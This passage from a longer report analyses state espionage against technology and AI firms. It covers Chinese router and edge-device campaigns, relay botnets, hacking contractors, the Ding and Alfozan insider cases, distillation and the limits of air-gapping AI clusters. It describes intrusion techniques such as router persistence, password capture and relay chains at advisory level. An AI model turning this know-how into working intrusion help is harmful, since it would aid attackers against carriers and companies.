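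These surveys are a poor guide to state espionage, because most of the breaches they cover are the work of criminals. Ransomware appeared in 44 percent of the breaches in the 2025 edition. Criminals who want a ransom also announce themselves, while spies try to stay hidden. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, the median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122. None of these figures measures the share of state operations that start with an edge device, but the following cases suggest that it may be well above 5 percent.

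### Two million scanning tasks in a day

On 26 August 2026 American officials exposed a group they call QTFY, which they said had been breaking into sensitive networks since 2018. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes the court papers. The group's scanning program, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable devices and tried to break into them, using a stock of more than 200 known attacks. On one day in 2024 it handled over two million scanning and attack tasks, whereas the hacker whom Stoll watched in 1986 tried about 450 computers in ten months.

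QTFY attacked products from at least 11 companies, including Citrix, Fortinet, Check Point and Microsoft. In September 2024 it used several zero-days in products from the American software company Ivanti to enter the networks of three Department of Energy national laboratories. It used the same flaws against the National Institutes of Health and an American manufacturer of security devices.

This may be the recent case most relevant to technical espionage, since the national laboratories do research ranging from batteries to nuclear weapons. But officials have not revealed what the hackers took, according to ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*. Much of the laboratories' work is unclassified, so the loss could be anything from staff emails to valuable designs. If the hackers copied technical documents when they broke into the device manufacturer,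 those documents might help them find new flaws in security equipment that other organisations use.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a Chinese campaign against telecom carriers and other organisations. The fullest official account of its methods is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued in August. They date the campaign to at least 2021, although SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) says the group has been active since at least 2019.

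The hackers mostly got in through flaws that the manufacturers had already announced, in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. One of the Cisco flaws dates from 2018. Prompt updates would therefore have stopped many of these break-ins. The agencies had seen no zero-days, but they wrote that they still lacked critical information about how the hackers first entered many networks, so zero-days may have played some undetected part.

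Once inside a router, the hackers changed its settings so they could return. They added their own addresses to the list of those allowed to connect, created accounts and opened extra ways to log in. Some Cisco routers can run a small separate computer system inside the main one, and the hackers kept tools there because owners rarely monitor it. They also deleted logs or switched them off.

The hackers next went after administrators' passwords. When an administrator logs in to a carrier's router, the router often checks the password with a central server. The hackers used the router's own diagnostic functions to record this traffic. They could also change the settings so that the router sent its login checks to a server they controlled. In at least one case, the owner had stored the key for decrypting the recorded logins in the router's settings, with only weak protection.

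With these passwords, the hackers could move from one router to the next. They could also move from one company to another, because carriers have private links to each other and to large customers, and tend to trust traffic that arrives over them. The agencies warned that the hackers might break into a device to reach a target through it, even if the device's owner didn't interest them.

The hackers recorded the traffic of particular customers and looked for subscriber details, customer records, the content of communications, network diagrams, equipment inventories and lists of suppliers. They sent out what they collected through tunnels, which wrap one stream of data inside another so that it looks like ordinary traffic between routers. Some of the data could leave over the direct links between carriers, where companies often place few limits on traffic. The hackers also used separate channels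 for different jobs and hid them in the busiest parts of the network. A carrier moves so much data every hour that it is much less likely to notice a theft than an engineering firm that suddenly sends out several large archives.

The intruders also watched for signs that they had been discovered, for example by breaking into mail servers or administrators' accounts. The agencies therefore advised victims to find every point of access, then close them all at once.

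SiliconANGLE reports that the hackers targeted more than 200 American companies and that the campaign reached 80 countries. Some of these targets may have kept the hackers out. A 2024 breach of American carriers exposed information about more than a million users, including senior politicians.

The advisory's technical account doesn't name the carriers. Lumen, which runs part of the internet's backbone, was one of them and said it had locked the group out, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen reports that it has locked out the Salt Typhoon group*. Norway's Police Security Service confirmed in 2026 that the campaign had also succeeded against Norwegian organisations, but ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'* notes that the service did not say which ones or for how long.

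The hackers also spent nearly a year in a network of the US National Guard, the country's part-time military reserve. From there they took passwords, diagrams and equipment settings belonging to dozens of organisations. This material would help anyone planning another break-in, though it isn't a technical secret like an engine design.

The agencies say that data stolen from carriers, hotels and transport companies can let Chinese intelligence identify people and follow their communications and movements around the world. The NSA obtained something similar from the Syrian telephone network in about 2010.

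### Hijacked routers as cover

Chinese groups now hide behind thousands of other people's devices, which they constantly replace, whereas Moonlight Maze's hackers used a series of hacked servers.

Most China-linked hackers hide their origin by routing traffic through networks of hijacked devices, according to CISA's *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices*. This is the American edition of an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners in nine other countries issued in April 2026. An operator typically connects to a rented server, then passes through several hijacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers. The last device is usually in the same region as the target, so an engineering company in Ohio might see only a login attempt from an American household's internet connection.

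Such a network is cheap to run, and several groups can share it. Some of these networks also have legitimate customers, which makes it harder to work out who made a particular connection. Companies used to block attackers with lists of known malicious addresses, but these lists are of little use when the addresses belong to ordinary households and change every few weeks.

The group Flax Typhoon used Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices over four years, including cameras and video recorders. The network peaked in June 2023 at 60,000 devices, according to The Hacker News' *New "Raptor Train" IoT Botnet Compromises Over 200,000 Devices Worldwide* (2024). The operators kept each device for about 17 days on average. In most cases their malware disappeared when the owner restarted the device, but so many devices were vulnerable that the operators could simply infect them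 again or find others.

Taking such networks down has had limited results. For example, public reports described a network called LapDogs in 2025 and again in July 2026. That December, Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) reported that researchers at Dakota State University had found it running on new servers within a month of the old ones going silent. The researchers recognized the network because its operators had reused old file names. They watched for about a month as the new servers became nearly ready for operations, then reported them to the FBI.

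### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group best known for breaking into American utilities, used to hide behind the KV-botnet, a network made up mostly of Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received updates. The FBI disrupted the botnet in December 2023. By then the group had started building a replacement that was much harder to find.

Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, disclosed the replacement, which it called Silent Train, on 28 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* describes how it worked. The operators built a new chain of devices for a session, with up to six devices between themselves and the victim. Their traffic started at a rented server outside the United States, passed through hijacked devices in other countries and exited through at least one in the United States. On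 the early chains, the operators restored each router to its original condition after one session.

Michael Horka, the report's lead researcher, said that the group could rebuild a chain in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). By the time a victim noticed something and asked the police to seize a router, it would have held no evidence. In early 2025 the operators began keeping hijacked business equipment in service for one to three months, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*.

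Volt Typhoon used other networks to look for targets and saved Silent Train for the break-ins. Each session usually had one to five victims, often only one. The group evidently chose its victims carefully, unlike QTFY with its two million tasks in a day.

It also used zero-days, which Salt Typhoon has not been seen doing. Black Lotus Labs confirmed four and suspected a fifth, all in management systems, which let a few administrators control many computers or network devices, sometimes at several companies. One confirmed flaw was in Versa Director, which internet providers use to run their networks. Attacks on American providers through it began as early as 12 June 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers discover China-linked hacking campaign targeting US internet providers* (2024). The other confirmed flaws were in products from N-able, Cisco and VeloCloud, and the suspected one was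 in Quest's KACE.

The management system already has access to everything it manages, so a hacker who controls it does not have to move from machine to machine as APT1's operators did. An intelligence service with only a few zero-days has good reason to use them on such systems.

Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of organisations that Silent Train had targeted them. They included American government bodies, telecommunications providers, defence contractors, utilities and universities with military ties. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets.

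These numbers are a poor measure of Volt Typhoon's overall activity. Horka warned against treating the findings as "a complete census" because the chains existed so briefly. Lumen also relies heavily on traffic that crosses its own network, so it could easily have missed chains that went another way. Horka said the group takes chains apart and builds new ones every day, which conflicts with Clubic's report that the network has been neutralised.

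### Spying or preparing for sabotage

Access to a power company's network could help a government steal information or cut off electricity. American officials told NPR that Volt Typhoon's targets were useful for both (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*). The table gives the main accusation against each group.

| Group | Main accusation | Said to work for | Typical targets |
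|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | Espionage | Contractors that serve the MSS and the military | Carriers, hotels, transport, government |
| Volt Typhoon | Preparation for sabotage | The military | Utilities, carriers, transport, defence contractors |
| Flax Typhoon | Espionage, perhaps with some preparation for sabotage | The military or the MSS, through a contractor | Taiwan, and American military systems connected with it |
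| QTFY | Espionage | The MSS, the military and paying customers | Federal agencies, national laboratories, defence contractors |
| Violet Typhoon | Espionage | The MSS | European and American political and government bodies |

*Κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) places Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon under the Chinese military and Violet Typhoon under the MSS. It is an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relays the Financial Times.

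The claim that Volt Typhoon is preparing for sabotage is mainly an inference from what it attacks and what it takes. A water company has few secrets that a foreign government would want, yet the group has kept access to some American critical systems for five years or more, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinese hackers using compromised networks to spy on Western companies*. Lee, of Dragos, said that a group his company follows, which closely matches Volt Typhoon, had reached the systems that control utilities' physical processes. He said that what it took there was useful only for causing disruption or destruction, not as intellectual property.

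The choice of states also fits this reading. Hawaii, California and Texas have large military bases, and the networks there would support American forces in a conflict over Taiwan. But these states also have many defence contractors, which a spy would want to reach for other reasons, and the operators used Silent Train to steal data as well as to keep access. So Volt Typhoon is probably doing some ordinary spying alongside its preparations.

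Flax Typhoon is harder to classify. CISA and its partners describe its work as espionage. But Dragos tracks an overlapping group that breaks into the computers engineers use to run industrial equipment and copies network diagrams, alarm data and information about how plants work. Someone planning an attack on a factory would want these files, and so might a competitor trying to learn how it makes its products.

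Whether an intrusion is labelled espionage or preparation for war may not matter much to a company that owns valuable technology. A group that has broken into a defence contractor's network to prepare for a war could quickly copy its designs if its superiors asked.

### The contractors and China's response

The MSS was already hiring outside hackers in the 2010s, when Turbine Panda broke into aircraft suppliers. Western governments have since named several companies involved in such work, including three in their advisory on Salt Typhoon: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. According to the advisory, these firms supply products and services to China's intelligence services, including units of the MSS and the armed forces. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* describes Sichuan Juxinhe as a likely front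 for the MSS because it does hardly any legitimate business. Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong also offers ordinary security testing.

QTFY operated from a company in Nanjing, and its members included former Chinese military personnel. The group used its own tools and also rented them out. According to Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster inside a China nexus state enablement model*, it offered customers a ready-made device for connecting to its relay network, and they could use a standard route or build their own. Customers of such a service need much less technical skill.

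Integrity Technology Group ran Raptor Train. American authorities took control of the network in September 2024 and sanctioned the company in January 2025. The European Union also sanctioned it, for helping attackers hijack more than 65,000 devices in six member states, as Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026) reports.

These measures did not stop the company. One of its hacking tools, FishHub, was still in use in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). FishHub still used the older method of deceptive emails to break into networks. It then gave Integrity's clients remote access or searched for particular files and sent them to the company's servers. The FBI seized seven internet domains in October 2026 to disrupt FishHub and another tool. About 20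 Taiwanese universities were confirmed victims.

The company's hackers also built a website where outsiders could read stolen email. iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools* reports that some of the material was available only to visitors from Xiamen, a Chinese city across the strait from Taiwan. Mandiant could never see how APT1's files reached their readers. In this case the FBI found at least one delivery system, though it carried emails and not engineering data.

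Using contractors also makes it hard to tell which service is behind an operation. The Financial Times linked Flax Typhoon to the military, but The Record, an American news site, reported that the MSS had hired Integrity, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*. Both could be right, since a company can have more than one customer.

China denied the accusations about APT1 and Su Bin. The Vanguard USA found no Chinese government response on Silent Train in any of the reports it reviewed. The recent accusations rest on better evidence than those of 2010, because investigators now have seized servers, named companies and contracts with the Chinese government. But much of the evidence that particular services ordered particular break-ins is still secret, so outsiders have to rely on the accusing governments' statements.

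### What these methods can reach if the network is isolated

A truly isolated AI cluster has no edge device facing the internet, so QScan could not find it and a relay network could not connect to it. A zero-day in a management system would not help a remote hacker either, as long as the administrators worked from inside the isolated network. None of the methods in the Salt Typhoon advisory would work remotely against such a cluster.

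Owners of isolated systems often make exceptions. Lee said the group that attacks edge devices within 48 hours looks for devices that contractors and remote workers use to get into industrial networks. Data centres have similar contractors. The firm that maintains the cooling system, for example, may want to check pumps and temperatures from its own office, and the owner may not think of that link as part of the cluster's network. If the cooling system shares any equipment with the cluster, hackers might be able to reach the cluster through it. Even if it doesn't, they might be able to shut down the cooling or the local power supply, which would stop the work but not give them any secrets.

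The office networks of the company and its suppliers would still be online. Inventories and supplier lists like those Salt Typhoon looked for would show what equipment the cluster uses and who delivers it. The NSA gathered that kind of information before it intercepted the phone equipment for a segregated network in 2013.

The isolated cluster's staff would be at least as exposed as anyone else, because they carry phones. A carrier records each subscriber's name and address, whom they call and which mast their phone is using. An intelligence service with these records could look for phones that arrive near the data centre every weekday morning and leave in the evening, and so compile a fairly good list of the people who work there. This would be easier for a site in open country than for an office in a city centre, where one mast serves thousands of other people.

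The same records would show where each employee lives and when he goes abroad. They might also show that he has started calling a debt adviser or a rival company's recruiter, which would interest a case officer looking for recruits. Norway's Police Security Service warned that Chinese intelligence recruits Norwegians who often believe they are working for a consultancy or a think tank.

Encrypted messaging apps hide what the employee writes, but his phone still connects to a mast. The company could make its staff leave their phones at the gate, which would prevent anyone from using them as microphones inside. But the carrier would still have a record of the phones being in the same place every working day.

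## 2022 to 2026: spying on AI developers

A phone company's records could help an intelligence service find an AI company's employees. In the two most prominent court cases about spying on AI developers, the accused already worked for one. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to a charge over a hidden recorder. Much of the other public information comes from company warnings and government accusations, which are harder to check.

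### What Linwei Ding copied

Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on the data centres where Google trains AI models, including the networking that lets thousands of chips work together on one model. His job gave him access to internal documents on Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and on its Nvidia chip systems.

The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, gives the fullest account of the trial. Ding copied text and screenshots from documents on Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private Google account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring.

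Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They alleged that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets, which is probably why some reports give a much smaller figure for the theft.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that these pages described Google's chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding therefore took designs and know-how for the machines that train AI models. He planned to build such machines in China and did not need a model's weights to do so.

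Google's monitoring software missed most of the copying. A member of the company's security team testified that pasting the text into notes removed the authors' names and folder details that the software relied on. The software also records about six million events a day as it tracks uploads and downloads.

### His two Chinese ventures

Ding began looking for work in China in 2020, and a recruiter introduced him to six companies there without much success. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing data security start-up. Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and Ding accepted but kept his job at Google.

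That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal library. Ding suggested waiting until he was in Beijing. He added that the documents were confidential, but that what someone knew was no longer confidential after they left the job.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ding and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training AI models and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. Several large investors turned them down. One wanted more detail on how the technology would work before it could judge whether the plan was feasible.

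Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, that October. By then he had joined a programme run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds new companies. Prosecutors said he had set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president so that he could write his own reference. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice-president, he downloaded a voice-changing program, though it is unclear whether the call took place. In November he told investors in Beijing that his team had developed Google's computing platform and could replicate and upgrade it.

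While Ding was in China, an intern at Google swiped Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Google could have noticed that Ding's laptop was connecting from another continent. In early December it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him about them. Google closed the case after Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents.

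Less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, apparently after signing that statement. Someone outside Google then told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google locked him out and called the FBI, which searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

### Private gain or direction by a service

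In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, American prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, but they need not show that the government arranged it. Judge Vince Chhabria made this clear before the trial when he rejected Ding's request to dismiss the case, Courthouse News reported.

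Prosecutors did not meet even that lower standard. On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The dates were central to his decision. Ding had uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023. He had met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and officials of a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. He had listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

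Chhabria accepted that this evidence suggested a plan to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But he saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding had intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it.

The ruling on Ding's espionage convictions concerned what he knew and intended when he copied the files. That is narrower than a failure to prove that he was working for China, which is how The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes it. But the trial evidence points to private gain. In June Chhabria had already written of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new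 US trial* (2026). Ding was an insider, but nobody has publicly shown that he was a human source for an intelligence service. The GE engineer, by contrast, received questions from Xu Yanjun, who also asked him to copy particular files.

Someone who steals secrets for private gain can still help a state. China's government offers money to engineers who return with valuable skills, and its state-owned companies buy what they build. Ding found these customers himself. If Zhisuan had succeeded, China could have gained a better AI supercomputer without any case officer's involvement.

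It is unclear whether Zhisuan would have succeeded. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them to his private account. The trial evidence does not support a later Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, which states that he gave the material to China. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the documents. His testimony was meant to help Ding, but at least one Chinese employer had similar doubts about Google experience. It told Ding's recruiter that Google's infrastructure was so specialised that the company's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

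On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Chhabria thought it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding's prison term is only about a quarter of the 46 months that Su Bin received for his part in stealing aircraft designs, and it might do little to deter an engineer considering a similar theft.

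### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a camera sensor, a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). A Chinese company makes the board, but anyone can buy one, so its origin is weak evidence of who wanted the recordings.

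Executives, and sometimes government officials, discussed sensitive matters in that room, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays Fortune's reporting. That article dates the installation to 28 September 2026, but a caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 5 October. Investigators also reported finding similar components at his home and, on his phone, photographs of another recorder and of television panels elsewhere in OpenAI's offices. They suspect he was preparing to plant more devices.

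The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He faces one charge, using a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, "or both", according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). They added that more serious charges might follow.

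The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from prosecutors' arguments for keeping Alfozan in custody. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and child left the country on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail.

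A recruited source might behave like this, but so might an engineer who had a job offer in his home country and a government willing to help him if he got into trouble. His lawyer also pointed out that he had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November, which would be odd if he was leaving for good.

According to investigators, records of his work at OpenAI show that he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal tool to ask about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state AI company. If they are right, he may have been more interested in OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia than in how it trains models. Such information would mainly help a company or government negotiating with OpenAI.

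American prosecutors had reason to worry that he would leave. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. A second former employee accused of helping them, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Saudi Arabia has therefore obtained secrets from an employee of an American technology company before, although it wanted users' personal information rather than technology.

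Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan in October but freed him on a $1 million bond in November. On 25 November prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December. The National expects the trial in January 2027. His lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character".

### Warnings to staff

The Wall Street Journal article describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a spy befriends an employee who is at a San Francisco playground with a child. The spy also brings a child and asks about the employee's work. The article does not claim that this has happened.

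Unnamed people familiar with the training told the newspaper about other precautions. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen filters on public transport, and to wipe their whiteboards in case a cleaner or kitchen worker is spying. The company has also warned them that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce them. Employees at Anthropic and Google, two of OpenAI's main competitors, have received similar warnings.

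These warnings are good evidence of what the companies fear, but they don't show how often anyone has tried these methods, because a security department has good reason to prepare staff for approaches that have not yet happened. The methods are plausible, since the MSS invited a GE engineer to give a talk in China and, according to German intelligence, approached thousands of Germans on LinkedIn.

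Estimates of how many spies already work at AI companies are weaker still. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number. Some other experts in the article also have a commercial interest in the problem, including the head of a start-up that sells software for detecting insiders and one of the start-up's investors.

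Technical knowledge also moves between AI companies for ordinary commercial reasons. Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files. The US Department of Justice has also charged two former Google employees with moving hundreds of files to channels on an outside communications platform, though those files may have been unrelated to AI. Such cases make spies harder to find, because an employee copying files for a foreign service can look much like one about to change jobs.

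### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's outputs. Someone sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains their own model to produce similar ones. Their model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities, though they never see its weights. AI companies also distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

A rival can collect a model's answers through the same website or programming interface that ordinary customers use. A million answers of 1,000 words each would come to only about six gigabytes of text, and a thousand accounts could collect them by asking a thousand questions each. Many of these accounts may look like good customers to the company.

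According to The Next Web, the White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The US government is itself competing with China in AI. Its accusation alone does not show that an intelligence service was involved, since Chinese AI companies have their own commercial reasons to copy stronger competitors.

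Distillation does not fit any of the four routes well. It happens over a network, like remote intrusion, but nobody has to break in. It also yields less than a copy of the weights would. The rival needs a reasonably capable model to start from and the chips to train it, and it learns only about the subjects it asks about. The answers may also reveal little about how the original company trained its model.

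### Would an isolated cluster have helped?

None of these cases confirms that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Ding's files described machines rather than model weights. In Alfozan's case, OpenAI said it had found no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. But a theft could still have happened, because a company might not notice that its weights had been copied, or might notice and prefer not to tell the public.

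The table classifies the cases and includes an assessment of what would have changed if the company had disconnected its training cluster from all outside networks but kept its offices online.

| Case | Status | Route | Effect of isolating the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, acquitted of economic espionage | Insider, who uploaded files over the internet | None, because the documents were on the office network |
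| Alfozan | Charged, pleaded not guilty | Insider who allegedly planted a recorder (close access) | None, because people would still talk in the conference room |
| Approaches to AI staff | Company warnings, partly from unnamed people | Recruitment and eavesdropping | None on the approach, though a recruit could take less from the cluster |
| Distillation | Accusation by the White House | The public service | None while the company sells access to the model |

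To stop Ding's uploads, Google would have had to air-gap the documents as well as the cluster. He would then have had to photograph his screen or smuggle out a storage device. At ten seconds a page, photographing all 14,000 pages would take about 39 hours, or 45 minutes a week for a year. The 2,425 pages with alleged trade secrets would take less than seven hours. The air gap alone would only have made the theft more tedious, though a guard who searched for phones and cameras might have caught him.

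Isolating the documents would also have disrupted work at Google, because the engineers who build and run its data centres presumably consult them all the time. Comparing the location of Ding's laptop with that of his badge would have been much easier, and might have exposed his absence weeks earlier.

These cases make an air gap look less useful than it probably is. Ding and Alfozan were both in California, where the police could arrest them, while a hacker who copied model weights from another country would be unlikely to appear in an American court. An air gap would work best against this kind of remote theft, which is also the kind least likely to have become public.

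## 2000 to 2026: what counts of known cases show about the mix

People who count known espionage cases disagree about which route is most common. CSIS, which surveys Chinese espionage in the United States, calls hacking China's preferred method. In *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage*, Eftimiades (2020) concluded from 595 cases that China mainly uses company employees. In January 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that oversees security at contractors with classified work, reported a shift from purely technical attacks towards approaches to people.

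The counts differ partly because they measure different things. The table takes DCSA's latest yearly figures from ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). The figures for Eftimiades, a former American intelligence officer, come from his own account in The Diplomat of the first 274 cases he counted, *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018).

| | CSIS | Eftimiades, in The Diplomat | DCSA, in ExecutiveGov |
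|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 2000 | Since 2000 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| What counts as a case | Publicly reported Chinese spying or covert influence in the United States | An act for China that fits American legal definitions of spying, trade-secret theft, illegal exports or covert influence | A contact from any country that sought sensitive information or technology from a contractor |
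| Number | 224 | 274 | About 2,900 |
| Breakdown | 46 percent hacking | 54 percent illegal exports (American cases only) | 28 percent approaches to experts |

### What each count includes

Smuggling explains much of the difference between CSIS and Eftimiades. More than half of his American cases in 2018 were illegal exports of military technology or of goods with both civilian and military uses. Somebody has to buy and ship such goods, so including these cases, which CSIS leaves out, makes human operations look more common. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 cases and noted that it had excluded 50 smuggling attempts, which would have made up about a quarter of the total.

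The 46 percent figure for hacking may be too low even by CSIS's own definition. CSIS counted 104 hacking cases in the previous ten years, which is 46 percent of the 224 cases on its list. If the figure comes from that count, it leaves out about 20 hacking cases from before 2011. Including them would raise the share to more than half.

Some of the other cases on the list do not involve recruited sources. In 2009 a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets after accepting a job at Nippon Paint in Shanghai. Like Linwei Ding, he was an insider, and CSIS does not connect him with an intelligence service. CSIS also lists undisclosed lobbying and the harassment of Chinese people living in the United States, which have little to do with technical secrets.

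Cooper (2025) reports in *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* that Eftimiades's collection has since grown to 855 cases. The MSS carried out half of them and the Chinese military almost 30 percent. These figures don't show the mix of methods, because the MSS uses both hackers and human sources.

DCSA counts attempts, most of which may have failed. Contractors sent it more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025, and it identified about 2,900 of them as foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology. Many attempts begin with an ordinary request, such as an invitation to speak at a conference or review a paper. The total also depends on how suspicious a contact has to be to be counted. An official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* said there were 30,000 contacts a year, of which 4,000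 or 5,000 were credible. DVIDS, a US military media service, reported more than 32,000 contacts in one year, with 3,000 to 4,000 considered serious.

In the previous report, résumés sent to contractors made up 28 percent of incidents, approaches to experts 21 percent and misuse of business relationships 16 percent. If DCSA files each incident under one method, hacking made up at most the remaining 35 percent or so. Email was the most common means of contact in both reports, at 32 and then 30 percent, but contact by email isn't necessarily hacking. It can be a stranger offering an engineer consulting work.

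### Who gets caught and who notices

A case enters a public count only if somebody notices it, works out who was responsible and says so publicly. Prosecutors usually concentrate on people they might be able to arrest. They sometimes charge hackers abroad, as they did over the C919 campaign, but a collection that relies heavily on court cases will still tend to overrepresent insiders and smugglers.

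Security companies have the opposite bias, because they watch networks and do not see meetings in person. Some datasets exclude human sources. For example, CSIS's *How the Chinese Communist Party Uses Cyber Espionage to Undermine the American Economy* cites a dataset of 114 Chinese hacking campaigns between 2000 and 2020, 90 of them for espionage. By contrast, PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre, has published a series since 1992 on Americans who became spies. Neither shows how common hacking is compared with the use of human sources.

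DCSA relies on what contractors notice. An employee can easily report a strange email, but he is unlikely to know that hackers have been inside the company's firewall for months. This probably makes approaches to people look more common, relative to hacking, than they are. Some of the suspicious résumés may also have come from students who simply wanted a job.

Carelessness affects the counts too. Eftimiades examined how well MSS officers and their sources hid their work. They made no real attempt in nine cases, took only simple precautions in 22, and used more sophisticated methods in eight. He thought the MSS probably lacked consistent training. That may be true, but careful spies are also less likely to get caught and so to appear in his collection.

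Some spies are discovered only after decades. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, stole secrets about the Space Shuttle, the C-17 and the Delta IV rocket. American authorities charged him in February 2008, and prosecutors determined that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. The CSIS survey, which begins in 2000, lists him under 2008, although much of his spying took place before 2000.

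### One campaign or several cases

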